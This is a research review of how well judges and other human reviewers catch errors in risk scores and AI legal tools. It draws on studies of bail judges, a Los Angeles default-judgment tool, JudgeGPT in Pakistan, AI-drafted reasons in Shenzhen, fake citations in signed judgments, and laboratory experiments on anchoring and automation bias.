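The clearest evidence of noise comes from judges' reactions to shocking cases. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Generally, a different judge had released that defendant. Over their next four shifts, the judges who heard these cases were 5.4 percentage points less likely to release unrelated defendants, and then they returned to normal. Low-skill judges accounted for the drop, with no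 detectable change among high-skill judges. The drop also fell almost entirely on non-white defendants, whose chance of release decreased by 10 percentage points. Misconduct among those released did not measurably decrease.

The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about the factors they consider when setting money bail. High-skill judges said they put less weight on demographics, especially race, and more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. This agrees with the court records, but the sample is small and the answers are self-reported.

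About one of the 3.5 percentage points that the weaker judges lose comes from habits that the researchers could predict from the recorded facts. The rest seems to come from judges treating similar defendants differently, for reasons that aren't in the reports. This makes the problem hard to fix with a simple instruction such as "ignore the address".

### Whether the judges had other aims

One objection is that these judges weren't trying to minimise misconduct. A judge might release a risky defendant to keep him from losing his job, and consider the release a success even if he later misses a hearing. She would look incompetent if she were assessed only on defendants' misconduct.

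Angelova and colleagues chose bail partly to limit this problem. The law in this city lets judges consider facts about a defendant only as they relate to the risk of misconduct, and the court tells judges so explicitly. A judge who pursues another aim anyway still does worse than the tool at the task the law gives her, but the researchers accept that her result would not prove she is bad at predicting misconduct.

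They went on to test several aims that judges might have:

- Judges might care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool.
- Judges might accept more misconduct in exchange for racial fairness. About a third of judges did produce a smaller gap than the tool between white and non-white defendants with the same likelihood of misconduct. But judges who did better on accuracy also tended to do better on fairness, so the weaker judges were not giving up one to gain the other.
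- Judges might favour or disfavour certain defendants. The researchers repeated the analysis within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool.

Whether someone is rearrested depends partly on where the police patrol, so a tool may look accurate because it predicts policing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore consider missed court dates a more trustworthy outcome, and the judges did poorly on that measure too.

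The replies are good but incomplete. The researchers didn't test groups defined by family circumstances, so a judge who released people because they had young children to look after could appear to predict badly at every age, level of education and type of charge. Ashesh Rambachan reached a more cautious estimate with a different method, using another set of bail decisions and weaker assumptions about what judges want. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Because this figure is a minimum and measures mistakes rather than performance against a particular tool, it doesn't contradict the 90%.

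Judges' reactions to shocking cases are harder to explain by a difference in aims. A judge who values defendants' jobs or families should value them just as much the week after an unrelated defendant commits a violent crime. If her release rate falls for a few shifts and then recovers, her judgment has probably changed for a bad reason. Some low-skill judges may also have had other aims, but those alone don't explain the evidence.

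### Why the two courts give different results

The Dane County judge compared well with the tool, unlike most of the city's judges, partly because the studies tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the judge received them, including the cutoff at which the tool starts recommending cash bail. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge required it in about 25%. A tool with a harsh cutoff can recommend cash bail needlessly in many cases even if it is good at ranking defendants by risk.

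The comparison by Angelova and colleagues removes the effect of the cutoff, so their result is about ranking alone. The same comparison in Dane County might also show that the tool ranks defendants better than the judge.

The judges also had different information. The Dane County judge read a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's life. Judges in the city mostly worked from a report and had usually decided before the hearing began. With only one judge from Dane County, nobody can tell whether that judge was typical or would have been among the best 10% in the city.

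### Reviewers who are not judges

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, child-welfare call workers spotted some of the scores that a software fault had miscalculated. This seems to reflect better on reviewers, but the workers were not judges, and they worked under different rules and with different information.

The bail judges also faced a different kind of error, because they were trying to improve on scores that had been calculated correctly. A miscalculated score may visibly clash with the rest of the file, for instance if it is very high for a family with no history of reports. Errors in a correctly calculated score are less obvious, because the score averages over many people and some of them will turn out differently. A reviewer could therefore catch errors caused by broken software and still make a working tool less accurate.

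In an early version of their paper, Angelova and colleagues also point out that the child-welfare study couldn't measure how much overrides changed the accuracy of the workers' decisions. The workers may have rejected some sound scores too.

Studies of other professions give mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite research finding that managers who more often overrode a hiring test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. Other researchers studied atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and found that patients' responses to treatment gave no measurable justification for most of doctors' departures from guidelines. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit. These studies don't show what judges would do, but they make it seem less likely that the city's results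 are peculiar to bail courts.

### Whether judges defer to the scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the evidence so far that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is no sign of the overreliance critics often fear. They cite judges' frequent overrides, the score's declining influence in Virginia, and the lack of any measurable gain or loss in accuracy in Dane County.

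This conclusion needs some qualification. The review states that the Dane County judge followed the recommendations 70% of the time after seeing them. In the interim data that Ben-Michael and colleagues published, that figure is 75.5%, and the judge agreed with hidden recommendations 69.9% of the time. The influence of the advice is the difference, 5.6 percentage points, which is indeed modest but comes from only one judge.

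Older observational studies suggest a larger effect. The review cites a 2019 analysis that combined 22 of them and found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. If half of defendants would otherwise go to jail, that would lower the share to about 39%. The analysts had little confidence in the 37% figure because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

Advice can also have a large effect in some cases and very little on average. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by making a decision. For example, a judge may expect less criticism for releasing someone who later commits a crime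 if the tool had recommended release. The 14-point drop in releases between scores 5 and 6 in the mid-Atlantic city also suggests that recommendations influence judges near the cutoff.

Judges should follow a recommendation when it is right, so this kind of influence isn't necessarily over-reliance. Studies of average influence can't show automation bias, because they don't identify the recommendations that judges should have rejected. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have good reason to say that nobody has shown widespread over-reliance, but this doesn't rule it out in particular courts or kinds of case.

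As a group, judges who rejected 54% of recommendations to detain were not rubber-stamping them. But the same judges accepted 88% of recommendations to release, and that rate doesn't show whether they read those reports carefully. A court could override often and still rubber-stamp one kind of recommendation.

Frequent overriding also doesn't show that judges catch errors. In the mid-Atlantic city, high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the tool for similar defendants and at similar risk scores, but the high-skill judges lowered misconduct while the low-skill judges raised it. Stricter limits on overriding would probably have made most of these judges more accurate, but would also have stopped the best ones from correcting the tool.

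## Whether judges catch errors in AI research and drafts

No published study appears to have counted how many errors judges catch and miss in AI research or drafts. Errors by a checklist tool or a drafting assistant should be easier to catch and count than bad risk scores, because many of them can be found by checking a single file. For example, a lawyer with enough time can look up whether a cited case exists or whether a debt is too old to sue on.

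The closest measurement of whether judges catch AI errors comes from Los Angeles, where law students reviewed real debt cases with and without AI. A larger trial in Pakistan involved working judges, but the researchers measured how many cases the judges closed and how good their opinions were, not whether they caught errors. The remaining evidence comes from a Chinese court where a language model writes out judges' reasons, and from signed judgments that cite cases nobody can find.

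### Law students and the Los Angeles tool

Worledge and colleagues first audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment without AI. In 4% they found a major defect that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a claim filed after the four-year limit. In 10% the amounts in the creditor's papers didn't match, and the court should have reduced the judgment. In 32% the creditor should have had to amend the papers first. The court receives as many as 30,000 requests a year, and the researchers estimate that it may be granting over a thousand erroneous judgments annually.

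The files average about 55 pages, and the research assistants who labelled them for the audit took about 14 minutes per case. Their answers matched 88% of the time on whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time. Taking the majority of three answers removes some of their mistakes but probably not all, so a few of the tool's apparent errors in the experiment may be errors in the labels.

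#### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, designed with a court attorney who specialises in default judgments. They randomly split the students into two groups in separate rooms. Both groups had the same files, checklist of seven requirements and ten-minute timer for each case. One group also saw the tool's answers.

Each answer came with a short explanation, and each citation linked to the original page with the passage highlighted. A student who doubted a payment date could open the page and check it. The researchers chose this design because earlier studies had found that explanations without checkable evidence can make people rely more on wrong advice.

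Each student received 12 cases, and the analysis uses 204 case evaluations from each group. Students with the tool were 25.9% faster and, on the average requirement, 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6.0%. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reported an accuracy gain of 4.9 points on a slightly different set of cases.

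| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date proved and claim in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
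| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Much of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer sound claims. On the last-payment requirement, the published rates imply that students working alone spotted 29 of 32 defects but rejected about 42 claims that met the requirement, while students with the tool spotted 31 defects and wrongly rejected about 23 claims. Of the 11 defects serious enough to rule out judgment, students with the tool spotted 9 and students without it spotted 8.

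The tool made a clearer difference when the creditor's request didn't match the complaint. Students with the tool rejected 17 of 18 such requests, while students without it rejected 11. But students with the tool also rejected slightly more of the sound requests, so their overall accuracy on this requirement was hardly different.

#### How many of the tool's mistakes the students caught

The tool often flagged defects in filings correctly, so catching a defect did not necessarily mean catching a mistake by the tool. Worledge and colleagues therefore looked separately at the tool's wrong recommendations. They report that students caught most of them but followed some.

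Seven requirements in each of 204 evaluations make 1,428 answers. Based on the accuracy figures, the tool got about 104 of them wrong, students who saw its answers got about 90 wrong, and students working alone got about 165 wrong.

Suppose the students caught just over half of the tool's 104 mistakes. About 52 would then have remained, so the other 38 of the 90 final errors must have been right answers that the students changed to wrong ones. If they caught more of the tool's mistakes, they must have changed even more right answers. These estimates come from rounded percentages and could be off by ten or so, but they suggest that the students lost a good part of what they gained from correcting the tool by overruling it when it was right.

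In the terms used earlier, the system's error rate e was about 7%, the catch rate d was above 50%, and the harmful override rate f was around 3% or higher. At those catch and override rates, review stops helping once the error rate falls to between 5% and 6%, so a modest improvement in the tool could eliminate the benefit of having these students check it. That benefit was already small, and the researchers note that the students' advantage over the tool alone was not statistically significant.

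The results also show some automation bias. Where the tool was wrong, students who saw its answer tended to do worse than students who didn't, though the differences were small on each requirement. The tool led some students into mistakes they would probably have avoided without it. Where the tool was right, seeing its answer helped, and that gain outweighed the loss.

The experiment's time limit may have distorted the catch rate, because the website saved every unanswered requirement as "Satisfied" when a student ran out of time. This default would have corrected the tool's mistake where it had wrongly flagged a sound claim, without the student noticing the mistake, but would have introduced an error where the tool had rightly flagged a defect.

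#### Whether court attorneys would do as well

The students had ten minutes for each case, while court attorneys average four. The reported time savings imply that students spent about 49 seconds on each requirement alone and about 37 with the tool. At the faster pace, checking the study's seven requirements takes just over four minutes. Court attorneys have over a dozen to verify, which would take more than seven minutes.

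An attorney who can't spend seven minutes may accept some of the tool's answers without opening the cited pages, which would let more of its mistakes through. Experience could reduce the number missed, since someone who has handled hundreds of these files may know at a glance which document to distrust.

Attorneys also start out less strict than the students. In the sample of 92 requests described earlier, the court rejected none, although six had major defects. The students who worked without AI rejected most of the defective cases they saw, partly because they had more time and an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks. The tool made over-strict students less strict, but in the court it would have to make attorneys who almost never reject a request stricter, and the experiment can't show whether it would.

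Worledge and colleagues think the tool might help more in court than it did in the experiment, because attorneys without it miss more. That could be true even if attorneys catch fewer of the tool's mistakes than the students did. A tool that is right about 93% of the time may improve on four minutes of unaided reading even when hardly anyone checks it. The court would then make fewer errors, but the attorney's review would contribute little to the improvement.

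The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, and Stanford University (2026) lists the tool among those its team is piloting and evaluating. A longer study could show whether reviewers come to trust the tool too much or too little after months of use, which a four-hour session can't.

Other experiments on AI in legal work are less informative about review. Worledge and colleagues cite one in which 59 law students completed drafting assignments much faster with GPT-4, with little or no change in quality. In another, with 206 law students, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The quality of the finished work can't show what share of the AI's errors the students caught, because it also depends on how many errors the AI made.

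### Judges with JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest experiment with judges has the same limitation. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe a trial of JudgeGPT, a drafting assistant they built with Pakistan's judiciary. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and the average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month.

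JudgeGPT is a retrieval system, like the Los Angeles tool. It combines a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family with a search of 129,235 Pakistani judgments and statutes. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases it has been given. Its answers have footnotes that the judge can open to read the sources.

The trial enrolled 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

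- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it in their work.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges took the general course and did not receive JudgeGPT.

The JudgeGPT course consisted of six evening lectures over three weeks. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with the tool, and learned to check its answers against the sources. Compared with judges who had no access to JudgeGPT, those who took this course sent about 212 more prompts, and those who had access but took only the general course sent about 25 more.

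#### How many more cases the courts closed

Pakistan publishes the number of closed cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues couldn't directly compare how many cases the three groups closed. Instead, they compared districts by the share of judges assigned to JudgeGPT and its course in March 2024. In a district with the median share, about 20%, courts closed an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than they would have with no such judges, a rise of 6.3% over the average district.

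This result is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the groups. Judges volunteered for the trial, so a district's share depends partly on how many signed up. The researchers found that districts with high and low shares looked similar before the training, but they have only one year of data from after it.

The size of the effect is also surprising. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3% rise, they must have closed about 32% more cases. Yet judges who took the JudgeGPT course sent only about five prompts a week on average over the first 40 weeks. A few well-chosen prompts might save hours of drafting, but such a large effect from so little use makes it more likely that something else also changed in those districts.

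#### How the researchers judged quality

The researchers looked at appeals because courts can close cases faster by deciding them badly. A 20-percentage-point increase in a district's share of trained judges was associated with about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 closed cases, a drop of less than 1%. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because it didn't hold up under their strictest statistical checks. The figures cover appeals to other judges within the trial courts, and reversals by higher courts may take several years to show up.

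They also compared opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. A GPT model chose the better opinion in each pair based on clarity, presentation of facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality. It preferred the later opinion in about 59% of pairs from judges who had taken the JudgeGPT course, and in 42% from judges without access.

To test the model's choices, two experienced Pakistani lawyers compared a sample of the pairs without knowing what it had chosen. The model's choices matched their pooled view 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73.0%).

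The opinions may not be typical. Lower courts in Pakistan don't systematically digitise their judgments, so the researchers collected about 4,000 opinions through the judges' coursework. A judge who knows an academy will read an opinion may choose a good one, or check it more carefully than usual.

#### Why this doesn't give a catch rate

Suppose two judges each receive ten wrong answers from JudgeGPT, and one removes nine before signing while the other removes two. Both may close more cases and write clearer prose. Their appeal figures will also look the same unless a party notices one of the eight errors the less careful judge let through and thinks an appeal is worth the cost.

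Many errors give a party no reason to appeal. If a judge reaches the right result but supports it with a misquoted precedent, the losing side has little to gain from pointing this out. Even errors that lead to appeals would be hard to detect in the overall appeal rate. The average district closes about 29,200 cases a year, so 30 extra appeals would raise the rate by only about one appeal per 1,000 cases.

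The comparison of opinions could also miss false citations. An opinion can be clear, well organised and convincing while relying on a case that doesn't exist, and none of the four criteria requires anyone to look the case up. Language models are good at writing polished text, so JudgeGPT might improve an opinion's score while adding errors.

Mehmood and colleagues sorted the prompts in judges' chat logs by purpose and found that nearly 60% asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge delegated more substantial tasks, such as assessing what the right decision would be or writing an order with little input. The answers to this last group need the most careful review, because the judge has done less independent work to check them against.

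The published results don't compare the errors in these chats with the judges' signed opinions. In principle, researchers could have lawyers identify the wrong answers in a sample of the chats, then check which ones reached the signed opinion. That would give a catch rate, at least for errors that can be traced from one text to the other.

Training may also protect litigants by changing what judges ask the tool to do. In the logs, judges who had taken the JudgeGPT course asked fewer open-ended legal questions, which are especially likely to produce invented answers. They more often asked the tool to improve or summarise text they had in front of them. This would reduce the number of errors they received, so their opinions could be sound even if they were no better at catching errors.

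### Drafted reasons in Shenzhen

A court in Shenzhen, China, has used a language model to write the reasons for judges' decisions, a more systematic use than in Pakistan, where judges choose what to ask for. According to Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, the judge usually makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning based on it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. They expect this pattern to last however good the technology becomes, because judges remain accountable for the result.

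A judge who decides before the model writes anything can't have copied the outcome from its draft. But Liu and Li argue that the process may make the judge's own mistakes worse by reinforcing what the judge already believed. Suppose a judge provisionally finds that a tenant owes three months' rent, having overlooked a letter in which the landlord waived one of them. The model then writes a fluent explanation of why the tenant owes all three, which makes the judge more confident. If the judge had written the reasons instead, they might have gone back through the file and found the letter.

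Checking the draft's citations wouldn't reveal this mistake, since every case it cites may be real. A catch rate wouldn't include it either, because the judge made the error and the model wrote the explanation it was asked for.

Liu and Li tested their argument in an experiment with real judges and describe the evidence as mixed. HKU Bulletin (2025), a magazine of Liu's university, later reported that this line of research had found AI may reinforce judicial bias, a slightly stronger claim than the mixed evidence supports. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown how often it changes a judgment.

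#### What the caseload figures show

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court presents its AI system as a success. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports the court's claim that each judge in the city handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the provincial average. The system now covers 85 procedures, from filing to document preparation, and the court says dozens more cities will adopt it.

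The figures come from the court that built the system and compare one year with the next. The comparison had no control group, so changes in the mix of cases, staffing or the pressure to close cases could explain part of the increase. The court built the system in 2024, so the earlier year may already include some use of it.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that in the three months after the system was introduced, Shenzhen's courts resolved 31% more civil and commercial cases, and judges in those fields averaged 49 a month, up from 33 the year before. It also says that each judge in the city averages nearly 600 cases a year, while the court's own claim works out to 495 for 2024. The two sources probably count cases or judges differently, which is another reason to treat the numbers as approximate.

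Even if the whole increase is real and due to AI, it doesn't show whether judges review drafts carefully. Over 250 working days, a rise from 495 to 744 cases is a rise from about two cases a day to about three. The judges may have found time for the extra cases by spending less on typing and searching, while still reading every draft as closely as before, or they may have read less closely.

No independent study of the quality of Shenzhen's AI-drafted reasons appears to have been published. Lou (2025), in the thesis *AI-assisted courts, trial efficiency, and judicial effectiveness*, studied automatic transcription of hearings and trials held without a clerk in Chinese courts, and found improvements in both efficiency and effectiveness. But a transcription system can save a judge time without proposing any legal reasons for the judge to check.

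### Invented authorities in signed judgments

Some failures of review became public when someone found false authorities in a judgment a court had already issued. The clearest examples are the 2025 rulings of Judges Neals and Wingate. Attorneys found the errors after publication, and both judges blamed staff members' use of AI.

A case in Johannesburg is less certain. Nzimande's *Judges under AI scrutiny* describes a dispute between separated parents over custody and schooling, decided by acting judge Themba Khaba. On appeal, three judges upheld his judgment. One of them, Ingrid Opperman, held in a separate ruling that at least 11 citations in Khaba's judgment were fictitious or materially inaccurate. Some gave the right case name with the wrong reference, or attached the wrong quotation to a real case. One case, *Lubbe v Volkswagen SA*, didn't exist.

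Opperman said the pattern was consistent with AI-generated text, but she made no finding on whether Khaba had used AI, because he had not yet had a chance to explain. She referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council, which can investigate acting judges for misconduct. The failure to check citations is confirmed, but the use of AI is only suspected.

In March 2026, the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's decision had cited fake case law, according to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026). Lee, a lawyer, also states that the judge used AI to write the decision, but she cites no admission by the judge or finding by another court, so this remains an allegation. She doesn't say who discovered the false citations or whether an appeal was under way. Quebec's courts have since adopted guidelines on judges' use of AI, but these don't require judges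 to disclose it. Lee points out that the parties' lawyers may have no sign that a judge used AI except a citation they can't find.

The Johannesburg appeal also shows why appeal results are a poor measure of review. The appeal judges upheld the judgment, so a study that counted only reversals would have recorded it as sound despite its 11 bad citations. Nzimande rejects the idea that a correct order makes such citations harmless, because other courts and lawyers rely on judgments. Later judgments can therefore repeat a false authority.

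#### Why these cases give no failure rate

These judgments show that false citations can get past a judge, and the American ones show that AI text can too. Checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes, so the errors probably survived because nobody checked, rather than because they were hard to recognise.

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many AI errors reached judges and how many the judges missed. Public cases don't reveal either number. Suppose five judgments with AI-invented citations come to light in a year. If judges received 10 drafts with such citations, they missed at least half, but if they received 10,000, the five known failures would be a tiny share, though hundreds more might have gone unnoticed.

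The public is also much less likely to hear about errors that judges catch than about errors they miss. When a judge finds an invented case in a draft and deletes it, there is usually no appeal, news report or published correction. For example, the law clerk's AI-written memo with fake cases became known only because a judge mentioned it in the Northwestern survey. Public cases therefore make judges look worse at catching errors than they are.

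They also leave out many errors that judges missed, because misdescribed cases and omitted facts are harder to spot than invented cases. When only one side takes part, as in most debt claims in Los Angeles, there may be no opposing lawyer to look for errors. These gaps make judges look better at catching errors than they are, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

A court could learn more by checking every citation in a random sample of its recent judgments, including those nobody has complained about. This would show how many false citations reach signed judgments, but not how many the judges had removed, because those appear only in earlier drafts. A court that keeps only the signed text therefore can't calculate what share of false citations its judges catch.

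## Why reviewers miss errors and which remedies have been tested

A court rarely knows which of its AI outputs were wrong, but researchers running a laboratory experiment do, because they insert the errors themselves. They can count how many errors each participant catches and change one condition at a time, such as how much time participants have or when they see the AI's answer. However, most participants are online workers, students or professionals from other fields, not judges.

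### Seeing the AI's answer first

People who see a number or a verdict before forming their own view tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested whether this happens when people check an AI's assessment of a criminal case (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024). They modelled the procedure on RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. An official sees its assessment and confirms or modifies it, without first recording a view.

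In their first experiment, 150 online participants from Spain each judged three criminal cases: a homicide, a threat and a trespass. For each case they read seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, although two were somewhat ambiguous. They rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI's assessment agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

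About half the participants saw the AI's assessment first and confirmed or modified it, then gave their own judgment with the assessment off the screen. The others gave their own judgment first and responded to the AI afterwards. These are the results for the third case, where the AI was wrong:

| | Saw the AI first (76 people) | Judged first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct | 28 (37%) | 49 (66%) |
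| Correct when confirming or modifying the AI's assessment | 26 (34%) | 32 (43%) |
| Accepted the AI's wrong assessment | 15 (20%) | 10 (14%) |

Seeing the AI's wrong assessment first clearly damaged people's own judgment, but judging first did little to protect their final answers. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's assessment and only 32 (43%) were right afterwards. Among those who saw the assessment first, 34% were right in the end, and the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

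Few people accepted the AI's wrong assessment outright. There were only three possible ratings, so the 35 people who saw the AI first and the 32 who judged first who were neither right nor in agreement with the AI must have chosen "medium". The AI's mistake mostly led people to compromise between its answer and the evidence. A court that counted only how often judges copied a wrong output would miss this effect. For example, a judge who would have released a defendant might set money bail after seeing a score that is too high.

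Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, following a plan they had published in advance. They removed the ambiguous statements and asked participants to rate the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. Each participant judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, participants who had already seen the AI's suggestion gave an average rating of 28, compared with 18 for those who had not. When the witnesses pointed to guilt but the AI suggested innocence, the average was 71 for those who had seen the suggestion and 80 for those who had not.

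The benefit of judging first again disappeared when people responded to the AI. Only 31.3% of those who judged first handled all three wrong assessments correctly, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the AI first. The cases were deliberately easy, so a lack of evidence can't explain the low scores.

### Too little time

Moving away from an anchor takes effort, so people under time pressure may stop adjusting too early. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts such as absences and past failures. They practised on 15 students and learned the right answer each time. Then they were shown an AI's prediction for each of 36 more students and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to judge each one.

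For eight of these students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with only about 10% of the other predictions, however long they had. More time therefore helped them reject wrong predictions without making them reject predictions in general. The estimated gain was about one percentage point per extra second, but with so few participants it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.8.

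Extra time seems to have helped much less with the AI's own mistakes. The published accuracy figure implies that seven of the 28 predictions the researchers left unchanged were also wrong. Even if participants disagreed with none of the correct predictions among those 28, they caught only about two in five of the wrong ones. The reversed predictions were probably easier to catch because the facts pointed to the right answer. A model's own mistakes tend to occur where the facts are misleading, and spending longer reading them may not help.

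### Persuasive explanations

An explanation is meant to help a reviewer notice wrong advice, but it can also make that advice more convincing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed the answers of 199 online workers who looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient they thought had the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI named the right ingredient three times out of four. It always explained its suggestion, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each substitute would save and how similar it would taste.

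When the AI was wrong, 8% of the workers who saw its suggestion with a plain explanation found the right ingredient, compared with 49% of workers who had no AI. Of those who saw the plain explanation, 64% chose the AI's wrong ingredient. Nobody received the suggestion without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the suggestion and how much from the explanation.

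*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations of AI recommendations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to AI advice the harder it is to check.

Some claims in court documents are much harder to check than others. A judge can check "The last payment was in March 2019, see page 14" in seconds, but checking "The evidence as a whole favours the creditor" takes as long as deciding the case. Drafted reasons often contain more claims of the second kind. Fluent writing may make the problem worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats this as a plausible concern that the studies it covers did not test directly.

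### Errors that are rare or hard to recognise

The laboratory experiments are a poor guide to how often reviewers miss rare errors, because the AI in them was wrong so often. It was wrong on a quarter of Buçinca and colleagues' questions and a third of Agudo and colleagues' cases, while the Los Angeles tool was wrong on about 7% of its answers. Inspectors tend to miss rare targets, so court reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did.

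A run of correct answers could also make a reviewer less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Every radiologist saw the same early run of right answers, so the experiment could not measure how much that run affected their ratings.

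In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the next seven. Three figures may be too few to change anyone's habits, but the result does not support the idea that a few early mistakes will keep reviewers alert.

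The kind of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that appeared in the table but broke one of the definitions, even though these were at the bottom of every screen. Similarly, a reviewer in a debt case who only compares the balance with the account statement would approve a balance that matches but includes a charge the law does not allow.

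Reviewers can even do worst on the largest errors. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students saw a short profile of each person and could get a recommendation from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers made the two sources' recommendations almost identical.

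Students were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small errors, and they made smaller changes when they did. Overall, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. The post does not give the size of these differences between large and small errors.

A likely explanation is that large errors occur when people do much better or worse than their profiles suggested. The student saw only the profile, so the recommendation looked reasonable. A judge has a fuller file but can miss an error in the same way if the fact that matters is in neither the tool's data nor the file.

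### Responsibility shared with the machine

A reviewer may look less carefully if someone else will check the work later or if some of the blame will fall on the tool. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, 66% of students preferred the model to an equally accurate human when they had to accept the recommendation unchanged. When they could adjust it, the share preferring the model rose by 7 percentage points, and students felt more confident in their predictions. Being able to correct the model apparently made them more willing to use it, although their corrections did not improve the results.

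Officials who use RisCanvi have another reason to agree with it, because anyone who modifies its assessment needs a different person to validate the change. Agudo and colleagues cite research showing that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time. The validation rule may partly explain this, but so may officials' trust in the tool or a lack of time. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies who is held responsible for a mistake, and neither Agudo and colleagues nor Sele and Chugunova ran one.

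### The reviewer's own preferences

How strictly people check advice also depends on whether they like its conclusion. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on a European Commission team, reports the largest of these experiments with professionals. The team recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose among applicants for a job or a loan.

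The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock and played a game that showed how much borrowed money they would repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, with their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and chose one from each pair. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers randomly varied the help they received:

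- 460 professionals had no AI.
- 474 had a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 had a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

Professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the discriminatory AI led them to favour men and to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

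They also overrode the fair AI to follow their own preferences. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italians. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI completely, but those with AI earned no more than those without it.

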